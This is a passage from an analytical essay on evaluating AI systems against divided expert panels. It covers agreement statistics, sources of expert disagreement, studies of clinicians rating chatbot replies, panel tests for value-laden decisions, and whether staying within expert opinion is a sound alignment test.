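Liu and colleagues tested the technique on simulated patients with prostate cancer, using three methods of measuring how much of a radioactive drug each part of the body absorbed. With 50 patients per trial, it identified the most precise method in 95 of 100 trials and ranked all three correctly in 91. With 200 patients, it was right every time. It did less well in simpler simulations with 200 true values each, where it found the correct order in 53% to 81% of runs. The lowest figure came from a symmetric distribution of true values, probably because it resembles the normal curve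 of the noise, which makes it harder to separate real differences between patients from errors that the methods share.

The rankings remained reliable when true values from the same patient were correlated, or when the distribution's shape differed somewhat from the one assumed. They became unreliable when the relationship between truth and measurement was strongly curved. The technique also assumes that noise is the same for small and large values, which is often untrue in medical imaging, and the team has not yet validated it on real patients.

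Even when all the assumptions hold, a shared bias remains hidden. If every true value were 1 ml higher and each method's offset were lower by 1 ml times its slope, the measurements would be identical. Only the limits the researchers choose in advance can rule out either version, so Liu and colleagues present the technique as a test of precision, not accuracy. An evaluator could include the AI and the experts as competing methods to see whose answers best track differences between patients, but in the first panel this would not show that everyone was 4 ml too high.

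### Evidence from outside the panel

A phantom, a test object of known size, can reveal a shared bias directly. If every expert measures a 10 ml phantom as 14 ml, they are all overestimating its volume. But a phantom would be a poor test of the prostate outlines, where the main difficulty was probably cancer that doesn't show up on the scan.

Pathology is better evidence about real tumours, though it also has errors. Yilmaz's team cut each prostate into slices 6 mm thick, estimated the boundaries in between, and multiplied the volumes by 1.15 because tissue shrinks after removal. Pathology is also available only for patients who had surgery, and their tumours may differ from those of other patients. Later outcomes cover more people but are harder to interpret. A tumour that regrows at the edge of the treated area may mean the outline was too small, but Larkin and colleagues note that surgical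 error or cells that resist radiation can also cause a relapse.

Evaluators can detect a shared bias with pathology for only some of the cases. Suppose the panel's mean is 4 ml too high on average, and its error varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 2 ml. Sixteen cases with known volumes would be enough to estimate the bias to within about 1 ml. Evaluators could then correct the panel's other answers before comparing the AI with them. *Advantage of whole-mount histopathology in prostate cancer* (2024), a review, describes such a correction, in which researchers used pathology to justify adding a 2 mm margin to tumour outlines drawn on MRI.

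Such a correction works only if the bias is similar in the remaining cases. In the study by Yilmaz and colleagues, the radiologist's median volume matched the pathology for tumours that looked suspicious on MRI (1.3 ml for both) but was too low for those that looked most suspicious (3.1 ml compared with 3.7 ml). Adding the same volume to every outline would make some outlines in the first group too large and leave some in the second too small.

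## Why do the experts disagree?

Suppose one radiologist recommends a biopsy of a lung nodule and another doesn't. The second may have looked at the wrong slice, may be worse at reading scans, or may not know that the patient smokes. Or both may put the chance of cancer at 15%, but one recommends a biopsy above 10% and the other only above 20%. They may also disagree about how bad a needless biopsy is compared with a missed cancer. In every case, the panel's data show one yes and one no. But an AI that sides with the second radiologist is wrong in some of these cases and defensible in others.

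Researchers who study data labelling list similar causes. *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (2026) cites too little information, lack of expertise, slips and subjectivity. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) add unclear instructions and stress that each cause needs its own remedy. They describe managers who treated every disagreement as an error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, which doesn't help if the task is unclear.

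### When does the spread excuse the AI?

Slips are random mistakes, which *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) attributes to things like fatigue or momentary inattention. Experts would usually withdraw such an answer on a second look, so an AI deserves no credit for matching it, though an AI that makes as many slips as a good expert can still be useful. Slips may explain only a minority of disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that people disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two datasets of preferences between AI replies, with pure error accounting for less than a quarter of those cases.

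Unequal skill among the experts doesn't justify the AI's answer either, because adding a poor reader to the panel widens the spread without making more answers acceptable. It is hard to tell who the poor reader is. If a biopsy or follow-up later shows which patients had cancer, a less skilled reader tends to have missed more cancers and raised more false alarms. A reader who misses more cancers but raises fewer false alarms may just be more cautious about calling something cancer.

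Missing information partly excuses an AI's decision. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists performed better when given contextual information about the case. If a scan fits two diagnoses equally well, an AI that names either has not misread it. But it has made an error if it presents one as certain when it could have given both or asked for the patient's history.

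The last two causes are easy to confuse. Let M be the cost of missing a cancer and F the cost of a needless biopsy. A biopsy has the lower expected cost when the chance of cancer is above

F / (F + M)

If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, the threshold for a biopsy is a 10% chance of cancer. For a patient with a 15% chance, waiting has an expected harm of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, compared with 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 for a biopsy. A radiologist who accepts this weighting but waits until the chance reaches 20% is applying it wrongly. So when experts agree on the weighting but use different thresholds, the AI should be judged against the threshold the weighting implies, not against the range of thresholds the experts use.

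A radiologist who considers a missed cancer only four times as bad has a threshold of 20% and is right to wait, because waiting now has an expected harm of 0.60. This is a different view of what matters, and no scan can settle it. An AI can reasonably be excused for taking either position here if informed experts can defend both. That doesn't excuse every answer in between, or switching positions without a reason.

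### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, studied how experts judge AI replies to people with mental health problems. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering risks such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and substance use, and four language models answered each message. Three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then each rated all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each one.

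The team measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies rather than from the raters or random error. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor.

| Factor | Reliability of one rater | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | −0.20 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.19 | 0.00 |
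| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| All eight factors pooled | 0.27 | 0.15 |

Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the pooled figure to 0.53. If other psychiatrists resembled these three, it would take about 11 of them to reach 0.80.

Agreement on boundaries, which covers how clearly a reply states the AI's limitations, was reliably worse than chance (95% interval for alpha −0.24 to −0.16). Rater C gave a 2 to 92% of the replies, and to 96% of those that rater A gave a 4. Alpha falls below zero whenever raters consistently use different parts of the scale. If one always gives 4 and the other always gives 2, it is about −1, even though neither is responding to the replies. The intraclass correlation for boundaries was slightly positive, so the ratings tended to rise and fall together from reply to reply. It is therefore misleading for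 Jafari and colleagues to write that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. The psychiatrists disagreed mainly about how high the standard should be, and much less about which replies were better.

The team also reports that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. Ratings differed from the three raters' mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. The average difference was also 0.60 for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, so the pattern isn't specific to suicide. The gaps between topics are also modest. For comparison, ratings of 3, 4 and 5 differ from their mean by an average of 0.67 points, and ratings of 4, 4 and 5 by 0.44.

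In interviews after the ratings, the psychiatrists described different clinical philosophies. Psychiatrist A, who gave the highest marks overall, first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, because a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. C, who gave the lowest marks, emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. On boundaries, C gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The difference between these two standards explains the gap in the boundary scores well.

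The link between philosophy and ratings is less clear for harm. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but later takes C's averages of 4.7 and 4.8 on the two harm factors to mean that C saw the most harm. If 5 was the best score on those factors too, C saw the least harm and was not consistently the strictest rater.

A panel of three can show that such disagreement exists, but not how common it is. Only one person represents each philosophy, so the study can't separate the philosophy from that person's habits. The team deliberately chose psychiatrists with different backgrounds, which probably increased the spread, although all three had trained in the United States. A different third rater could have changed the boundary result considerably. No one rated the same reply twice, so we don't know how many ratings were slips. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence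 proof and say other panels need to replicate it.

### How much a clearer question helps

Clinicians can agree closely about suicide when they are asked the narrower question of how much danger a person is in. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists graded the suicide risk in 20 posts on a four-level scale. Their weighted kappas were 0.94 to 0.96, and they never differed by more than one level. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), three clinicians judged chatbots' replies to teenagers and reached an alpha of only 0.55 after two practice sessions. One difficulty was how a reply should balance asking about risk against raising concerns that the teenager didn't have.

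A detailed rubric can raise agreement even on replies. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians used one to rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians per conversation. Alpha was 0.77, and the published counts imply that pairs of clinicians gave the same rating 83% of the time. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that 15 clinicians using an earlier version of the rubric matched each other only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the aspect they were rating. The rubric may not explain the whole improvement, because the six clinicians also trained together and received feedback between batches, and all of them worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test.

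The rubric also settles some of the disputed questions in advance. It classes failing to remind users that they are talking to an AI as "suboptimal", which is close to the issue that divided psychiatrists A and C. High agreement therefore shows that clinicians can apply the same rule, but not that they would all have chosen it. Some disagreements were still stark, with one clinician choosing "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm" in 63 of the 229 mismatched pairs.

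### Where physicians' disagreement comes from

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* used a much larger panel. HealthBench is a dataset for evaluating AI health advice, in which physicians judge whether a reply meets a written criterion. The analysis covered 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians. Each of the 29,511 cases combined one conversation, one reply and one criterion, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. A statistical model split the variation in the judgments into three parts:

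| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| How strict the physician is in general | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician is applying | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The small first figure means that few physicians were consistently much stricter than their colleagues, unlike the three psychiatrists. Part of the 81.8% isn't disagreement, although the paper treats it as noise in physicians' judgments. The model has no separate term for the case, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between replies, such as when one plainly meets a criterion and another plainly fails it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that differences the physicians agreed on make up about 23 of the 82 percentage points, and disagreement about 59.

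The researchers then looked for features that predict which cases divide physicians. The criterion explained 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement, and value-laden wording in the criterion explained about 1%. No two medical specialties differed reliably. Programs that analysed the meaning of the text did no better than chance at predicting disagreement. Physicians agreed more on clearly good or clearly bad replies than on borderline ones, but this explained about 3% of the variation after the researchers removed most of the built-in overlap between the two measures.

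The most informative result concerns uncertainty. Physicians had separately classified some of the conversations by whether information was missing or the medicine itself was uncertain:

| Type of conversation | Cases | Share with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Physicians may find it easier to agree that a reply should admit uncertainty when medicine has no firm answer than to agree on how many questions a chatbot should ask before giving advice. Disagreement was highest, at 30%, on criteria about seeking context. Adding the missing details to the conversations would probably reduce disagreement, but evaluators could then no longer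 test whether the AI asks for details when it should.

Even this feature explained only 3.4% of the variation, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained. About 94% of the cases had only two physicians, and no physician judged the same case twice, so the data did not let the researchers separate slips from stable differences of opinion about particular cases.

### Disagreement can be a warning sign

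Disagreement can also carry information about the patient. In *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh found that annotators agreed slightly less on malignant lesions than on benign ones, with mean Dice scores of 0.75 and 0.79 respectively. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the variation between lesions, which had a standard deviation of about 0.22 in both groups. Agreement is probably lower for malignant lesions because their edges tend to be less regular and so harder to trace.

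The link was strong enough to be useful. Programs that learned to predict both the diagnosis and the annotators' agreement were about 4% better at diagnosis on average across five datasets. The link also means that evaluators who ignore an AI's errors wherever experts disagree will ignore slightly more of its errors on cancers than on other cases.

### How to find the cause

An evaluator can often narrow down the cause by collecting more than one round of answers. These are the results to expect from each kind of disagreement:

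| Cause | The same expert rates again | Experts receive more information | Experts discuss, then rate again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Answer usually changes | Little effect | Disagreement usually ends |
| Unequal skill | Answer usually stays | Little effect | Narrows if the group recognises the better reader |
| Missing information | Either is possible | Disagreement narrows | Little effect |
| Different thresholds, same costs | Answer usually stays | Narrows if the case becomes clear-cut | Narrows if they work through the costs |
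| Different views of what matters | Answer usually stays | Narrows if the case becomes clear-cut | Often persists |

Repeat ratings show how much of the disagreement comes from experts who are inconsistent with themselves. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* cites a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Different pathologists agreed on atypia 43% of the time, so most of this disagreement would remain even if one pathologist read every slide. Repeat ratings are rare. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which 56 reported them. Experts who give the same answer twice have not made a slip, but they can still be repeating a mistake, and those who change their answer may have reconsidered rather than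 been careless the first time.

Variance decomposition, the method used on HealthBench, separates how strict each expert is overall from disagreement about particular cases. It works best when every expert rates every case, and it needs repeat ratings to separate stable opinions from slips. It can't show whether a strict rater is more skilled, is more cautious or has different values. The result also depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed the same kind of labels under two assumptions. Disagreement mainly reflected stable personal tendencies when each annotator could have their own correct answer, but ambiguous items appeared as a source of error when there was assumed to be one shared answer.

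Having experts discuss a case and then rate it again shows which disagreements they can resolve. The three specialists on a breast biopsy panel agreed only 75% of the time before they met to discuss the cases, according to *Study Looks at Accuracy of Breast Biopsy Results*. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) examined why some disagreements persist after discussion. According to a University of Waterloo summary, 36 experts identified stages of sleep and discussed 4,543 cases. The experts' backgrounds, the quality of the data and the clarity of the guidelines affected how often they disagreed at first and whether they could resolve those disagreements.

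Experts may agree after a discussion because they were persuaded or because they deferred to a senior or persistent colleague. Having them rate again later, in private, would help to distinguish the two. Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion would have helped the psychiatrists in their study, because one of them would have had to give up a clinical philosophy, but they didn't test this.

Asking experts for their reasons is the most direct way to find a difference in values, but experts don't always describe their own judgment accurately. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model reproduce nine experts' scores for business proposals. One method adjusted the model using each expert's background and a few examples. Adding the expert's stated criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate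 for only one. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may have been rationalisations, though a larger model might have made better use of them.

The experts also changed most of their own scores when they rated some proposals again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The published percentages are all multiples of one-eighth, so the sample may have been very small. The model matched the experts' scores about a third of the time on technical validity, market size and specificity, but less than 10% of the time on innovativeness, need and competitive advantage. Lin and colleagues suggest that the harder qualities depend more on outside knowledge and values. That doesn't fully explain the pattern, since judging the size of a market also takes outside knowledge.

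Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their philosophy before they start rating. Evaluators can then check whether the stated philosophy predicts the scores, as C's rule about reminders did for boundaries. Evaluators can also ask for a probability and a decision separately. If both radiologists put the chance of cancer at 15% but only one recommends a biopsy, they agree about the scan. The evaluator can ask each of them how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy. If both say nine times worse, the one who would wait has made a mistake. If the one who recommends the biopsy says nine and the other says four, each decision follows from that radiologist's values.

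## Can the same tests be used on decisions about values?

The right answer to a value-laden decision depends partly on what ought to count, and not only on facts. The radiologists who weigh a missed cancer differently face such a decision, and so does a chatbot deciding whether to tell a user's family about a risk. Evaluators can calculate Krippendorff's alpha for moral verdicts as easily as for nodules. The substitution test that He and colleagues designed is also meant partly for subjective tasks, where there may be no correct label and the question is whether a model's answers blend in with people's. But the medical tests also assume recognised experts, independent judgments, comparable cases and a meaningful distance between answers.

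### Which assumptions survive?

For example, an adult might tell a chatbot that they have stopped taking their heart medication and ask it not to tell their sister, whose number they gave as an emergency contact. The chatbot can keep this private while urging them to see a doctor, ask permission to call the sister, or call her without permission.

It isn't obvious how far apart these answers are. Someone who cares most about consent will think asking permission is close to staying silent and calling without permission is far from both. Someone who cares most about the sister finding out in time may think staying silent is far from the other two. Numbering the options 1, 2 and 3 would hide this difference. Evaluators could count only exact matches, as the alternative annotator test does for categories, but then a slight departure counts as much as a grave one. He and colleagues cite research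 that treats a judgment as a weighted sum of cues, in which even experienced people weight the cues differently. If that is right, no single measure of distance will suit a whole panel. Evaluators can still ask each member which answers they would accept.

The assumption that there are recognised experts is the hardest to defend for decisions about values. We can identify radiologists by their training and experience, and pathology sometimes shows how good they are, but no comparable test can show whether the chatbot should have called the sister.

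If evaluators collect the answers separately, the answers are independent, but only in a limited sense. Ten doctors who would all keep the secret may be applying one rule from their professional code, so their agreement is weaker evidence than ten separately reasoned opinions. Evaluators also can't easily call this a shared bias, because they would need to know the right answer.

Comparable cases are harder to get. Hu and colleagues could average over 124 lung images because every image posed the same task. With the chatbot, small changes turn the case into a different question. The user might be 16, the sister might be violent, or the medication might be for hay fever. The average depends on how often the case writer includes each version, and a confidence interval from resampling the cases describes only that mix. Averages also let good answers offset bad ones, which makes little sense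 if a bad one exposed a user to a violent relative.

### A test for the chatbot's decision

A workable test has five steps:

1. Choose the panel, and write down whom it is meant to represent before anyone answers.
2. Ask each member privately what the chatbot should do and which options would be unacceptable.
3. Measure the distance from an answer to a member. It is 0 if the answer is that member's first choice, 1 if the member finds it unacceptable, and 0.5 otherwise.
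4. Leave out each member in turn, and compare the chatbot's distance from the remaining members with the distance of the person left out.
5. Report the results for each group, along with the share of members who find the chatbot's answer unacceptable.

The second step resembles the proposal by Guerdan and colleagues to let raters tick every option they find reasonable. It also removes the need for a single shared distance, although the evaluator still chooses the value of 0.5.

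Suppose the panel has ten patients and ten relatives of patients, who hold one of three views:

| View | Patients | Relatives | First choice | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy first | 6 | 2 | Keep it private | Call without permission |
| Permission first | 2 | 2 | Ask permission | Call without permission |
| Safety first | 2 | 6 | Call without permission | Keep it private |

If the chatbot keeps the matter private, its mean distance from the patients is (6 × 0 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 0.30. A patient's own answer is on average 0.47 from the other nine patients. The chatbot passes if its distance is no larger than the members' own:

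| Chatbot's answer | Patients only | Relatives only | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it private | 0.30 (pass) | 0.70 (fail) | 0.50 (pass) |
| Ask permission | 0.40 (pass) | 0.40 (pass) | 0.40 (pass) |
| Call without permission | 0.80 (fail) | 0.40 (pass) | 0.60 (fail) |
| Members' own answers | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

A chatbot that keeps the secret passes with patients but fails with relatives. It also passes on the combined panel, where the pooled figure doesn't show that six of the ten relatives find its answer unacceptable. The combined panel is also easier to satisfy because its members disagree more. With a margin of 0.1, all three answers would pass, including calling without permission, which 12 of the 20 members reject.

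Asking permission passes everywhere, although only four of the 20 would choose it. It is a compromise, like answering 15 ml when one school says 10 and the other says 20, but here the members have said that they can accept it. The safety-first members might instead have found it unacceptable, if they thought that asking would only prompt the user to delete the sister's number. The chatbot's distance from the relatives would then rise to 0.70, compared with 0.58 for the relatives' own answers, and it would fail with them.

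A real test would repeat this over many cases, fix the margin in advance and use larger groups. If six of ten relatives reject an answer, the share among all relatives could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. Evaluators who want to generalise to a population therefore have to account for sampling variation in people as well as in cases. SegAgree, for example, does not do this. Asking some members the same questions again weeks later would show how many of the differences are stable. The evaluator should also remove any option that the law forbids, or the panel may endorse it.

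### Are there experts on values?

If the verdict depends so heavily on the panel, someone has to justify who is on it. One view is that nobody is an expert on values, so no panel deserves special weight. People normally demonstrate expertise through results, and moral judgments have no agreed results to check. Trained philosophers also disagree, and training doesn't seem to protect them from some ordinary inconsistencies. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's.

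*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) defends using experts to judge AI on sensitive topics. It cites Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is reliable when a field has regularities and people have learned them through long practice with feedback. The paper suggests that evaluating sensitive content may meet these conditions, along with medical diagnosis and legal reasoning. The argument is convincing for the factual side of such judgments. A nurse who has called many relatives knows how often patients then stopped confiding in the clinic. But the nurse can't learn from feedback how much a patient's trust is worth compared with an earlier warning to the family.

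Ethicists can help in a different way, because they know the standard arguments and can notice when someone treats two similar cases differently without a reason. This is a good reason to have them write the cases or question the panel, but a weaker reason to give them extra votes. Patients and relatives have another kind of claim, because they live with the consequences and know things about them that outsiders don't, whether or not they are better at ethics. That doesn't settle the weights either, since patients and relatives want different things here, and panel volunteers may not be typical of either group.

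Dividing the question among three groups is probably the most defensible arrangement. Professionals estimate what would happen under each option, affected people say which outcomes they could accept, and ethicists look for inconsistencies. Somebody still has to decide how many patients and how many relatives to include, which can't be settled by measuring agreement.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) make the choice explicit in *Jury Learning*. Developers usually train toxic-comment detectors on the majority label, so the views of smaller groups disappear. Jury learning instead trains a model to predict how each annotator would rate a comment. A moderator then specifies a jury, for example 12 people of whom half are women and a third are Black. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict. It can also show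 who would have dissented, or how another jury would have decided.

When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed. The make-up of a panel therefore matters in practice, but this doesn't show that the new classifications were better. The jurors are also predicted by a model. If an annotator rated only a few comments, the prediction relies more on data about similar people, so a jury can end up containing a group's average view instead of a person's. For a decision as serious as calling a relative, evaluators could use predicted jurors to find the cases where the choice of panel matters most, then have real people judge those cases.

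Predictions aren't needed if enough people rate every item. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected that many safety ratings of chatbot conversations for *DICES Dataset*. One part contains 990 conversations, each rated by 60 to 70 people from the United States and India. The other contains 350 conversations, all rated by the same group of more than 100 people. The dataset records each rater's gender, age and ethnicity, so researchers can see whether one group finds a conversation unsafe when another doesn't.

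A typical panel of three is too small for such comparisons, and even 64 raters give only a rough estimate for a single conversation. If 32 raters come from each country and each group is evenly split, the share in each country who call the conversation unsafe has a 95% margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Comparisons across hundreds of conversations are much more precise. Demographic groups are also an imperfect guide to values, because people of the same age and ethnicity can disagree as much as the patients in the example, and group averages hide that disagreement.

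### Covering the answers or matching the proportions

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model could respect a divided panel. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions the public will tolerate.) A steerable model can adopt a particular perspective when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, much as a segmentation model with a generalized energy distance of zero draws each outline as often as the experts do.

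These aims can conflict. On the combined panel, 40% would keep the matter private, 20% would ask permission and 40% would call the sister. A chatbot that matched these proportions would call the sister of two users in five without permission, and chance alone would determine which users. Matching the panel would be desirable in a simulated opinion survey, but terrible in a chatbot that can make phone calls.

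Covering the range works well if the user asks what a chatbot ought to do, because a reply can explain all three positions. A chatbot that has to act can't cover the range, since it can't both call the sister and leave her alone. Steering helps if users choose a setting in advance, such as "never contact anyone without asking me". The user then makes the decision instead of the panel, but relatives may object that they never had a say.

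Sorensen and colleagues also found that models matched the spread of human survey answers less well after alignment training. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues asked 1,209 Americans whether models' replies to 60 questions represented their own view. They scored each model by the share of distinct viewpoints its replies covered, and eight models averaged only 0.35 to 0.41. Using this measure means treating the views people hold as the ones worth covering. Someone still has to decide whether every common view is reasonable and whether a rare view should be included.

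### Turning experts' standards into an automated judge

Goldfarb and colleagues put experts' judgments to work in an automated system that assesses how AI models report the news. All of them are affiliated with Forum AI, which builds such evaluations. They interviewed senior people from fields such as intelligence, law and journalism, and a small internal group turned the interviews into written standards. Two other experts then applied the standards independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. Finally, the team adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced the experts' labels, and tested it on new items:

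| Judgment | Alpha between the two experts | Judge's F1 against the settled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the reply is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The team had set a minimum alpha of 0.67, which political lean narrowly missed. The two columns use different measures, so they don't show whether the judge does as well as an expert, but a rough comparison is possible for neutrality. If about 60% of the replies failed the neutrality standard, as the sizes of the test sets suggest, an alpha of 0.72 means the experts agreed on about 87% of replies. The senior expert sided with one of them on the rest, so each expert matched the final label about 93% of the time on average. The judge matched it 86% of the time. The experts have an advantage because their own answers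 helped create the labels, but the judge hasn't clearly reached their level.

Neutrality is the most value-laden of these judgments, and the standards settle much of it in advance. If a user asks for an argument for one side, a one-sided reply counts as neutral and a refusal as a failure. Other people might reasonably reverse this. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that their definition may not be the best, and agreement among experts shows only that they can apply it consistently.

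The paper also reports that expert guidance beats a capable model working alone. With the experts' standards, the judge's kappa for spotting bad sources was 0.79. Two AI coding agents that wrote their own rubrics scored 0.03 and 0.30. But "bad" included all commercial and informal content, a definition the agents had never seen. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether they scored low because they didn't know the panel's rules or because they judged poorly. A fairer test would give an agent the written standards without further adjustment.

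Goldfarb and colleagues' treatment of deep disagreement is the part of their work most relevant to values. They accept that good experts sometimes simply disagree, which they call "reasonable pluralism". They refer such cases to a larger group, which takes a majority vote if it can't agree. The resulting label looks the same as a unanimous one. In the chatbot case, a majority label would erase the difference between patients and relatives. The team plans to mark ambiguous cases in future, and says it doesn't know whether another panel of equally qualified experts would have set materially different targets. Recruiting a second panel would be the most useful next experiment.

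### Predicting which research experts prefer

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. These judgments are partly about values, since a good choice depends on what matters as well as what will work. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals, with four researchers assigned to each group of three. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

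Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to trace 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, and 17% from one researcher misreading the proposal. So only about a fifth of the disagreements were clearly about values.

The researchers agreed surprisingly little. This is how often their preferences matched those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, where a coin would match about half the time:

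| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone didn't increase the researchers' agreement with colleagues outside the conversation. Agreement rose only for judgments they still felt strongly about afterwards, which were less than a fifth of the total. Comparing them with the other pair is good design, because two people's judgments are no longer independent once they have talked.

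The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. That researcher's preference is the label. To estimate how well other experts would do, the team drew a score for each proposal from the other discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. The result matched the label 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, the match rate was 83%.

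Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, matching 60% of the labels, and the rest were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and if all 19 models had guessed independently, the chance of at least one reaching 60% would have been nearly one in two. Luck is a less likely explanation for Fable 5's result because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it also reached 58% when it scored each proposal separately. Its 17-point shortfall is within the allowance of 0.2 that Calderon and colleagues suggest for experts, but 92 pairs are too few to show that the true shortfall is under 20 points.

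Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If that figure comes from the same runs, it matched about 23% on the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. The instructions told researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question. Models saw the same instructions but often favoured the more direct answer. When the team hid the question, the models' scores on these 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Part of the gap between models and experts therefore comes from different criteria, and a clearer prompt might reduce it.

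General ability doesn't seem to be enough for this task. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents at the time. The lowest score of any model was about 41%, which could be bad luck with only 92 pairs. A model that reliably scored below chance would have a consistent preference that the researchers don't share, as Fable 5 seems to have on the 18 pairs.

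It is also unclear how carefully the researchers formed their opinions. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that each researcher spent about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 used little text for its reasoning and couldn't search the web. Another wondered whether the models should have been able to debate, as the researchers did. The ten researchers came from two organisations and had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. More senior researchers might have preferred different proposals.

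Baig and colleagues cite other studies that score research judgment against citation counts, publication or experimental results instead of raters' preferences. These studies measure something different, because a model may be good at predicting which experiment will work and still disagree with researchers about which one is worth running.

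## Is staying inside the range of expert opinion a sound test of alignment?

An AI is aligned to the degree that it acts in ways the people it serves intend or could justify. Nobody can measure this directly for a decision that divides experts. One possible substitute is to call the AI aligned if its answers stay within the range of expert opinion. An AI that advises on lung nodules would pass this test if, for every patient, some competent radiologist would have given the same advice.

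This criterion comes in three strengths:

- Range: each answer, taken alone, is one that a competent expert could give.
- Pattern: the AI's answers as a whole resemble those of a single expert. If radiologists each recommend a biopsy for 20 to 40 of the same 100 patients, an AI that recommends it for 70 fails, even if some radiologist would agree with it about each of the 70.
- Distribution: in each kind of case, the AI gives every answer as often as the profession does.

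An AI can match the distribution of expert opinion without deciding cases the way a single expert normally would. If it copied a randomly chosen radiologist's advice for each patient, its advice would match the profession's overall distribution. But it could give opposite advice to two patients with identical scans, which a careful doctor would not do.

None of the three versions is either necessary or sufficient for alignment:

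| Version | Must an aligned AI meet it? | Is an AI that meets it aligned? |
|---|---|---|
| Range | No, because it may be right where the experts are wrong | Not necessarily, because small leanings add up |
| Pattern | No, for the same reason | Not necessarily, because the experts may share a bias |
| Distribution | No, because it need not repeat the experts' mistakes | Not necessarily, because it does repeat them |

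Even the range test depends on how the range is defined. If it runs from the lowest to the highest answer on a panel of n experts, another expert from the same profession would fall inside it with probability (n − 1) / (n + 1). With three experts, that is only 50%, so the test would reject half of a real expert's answers. Reaching 95% takes 39 experts. With a smaller panel, evaluators can instead estimate a band that would contain 95% of the profession's answers.

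### Why the criterion is attractive

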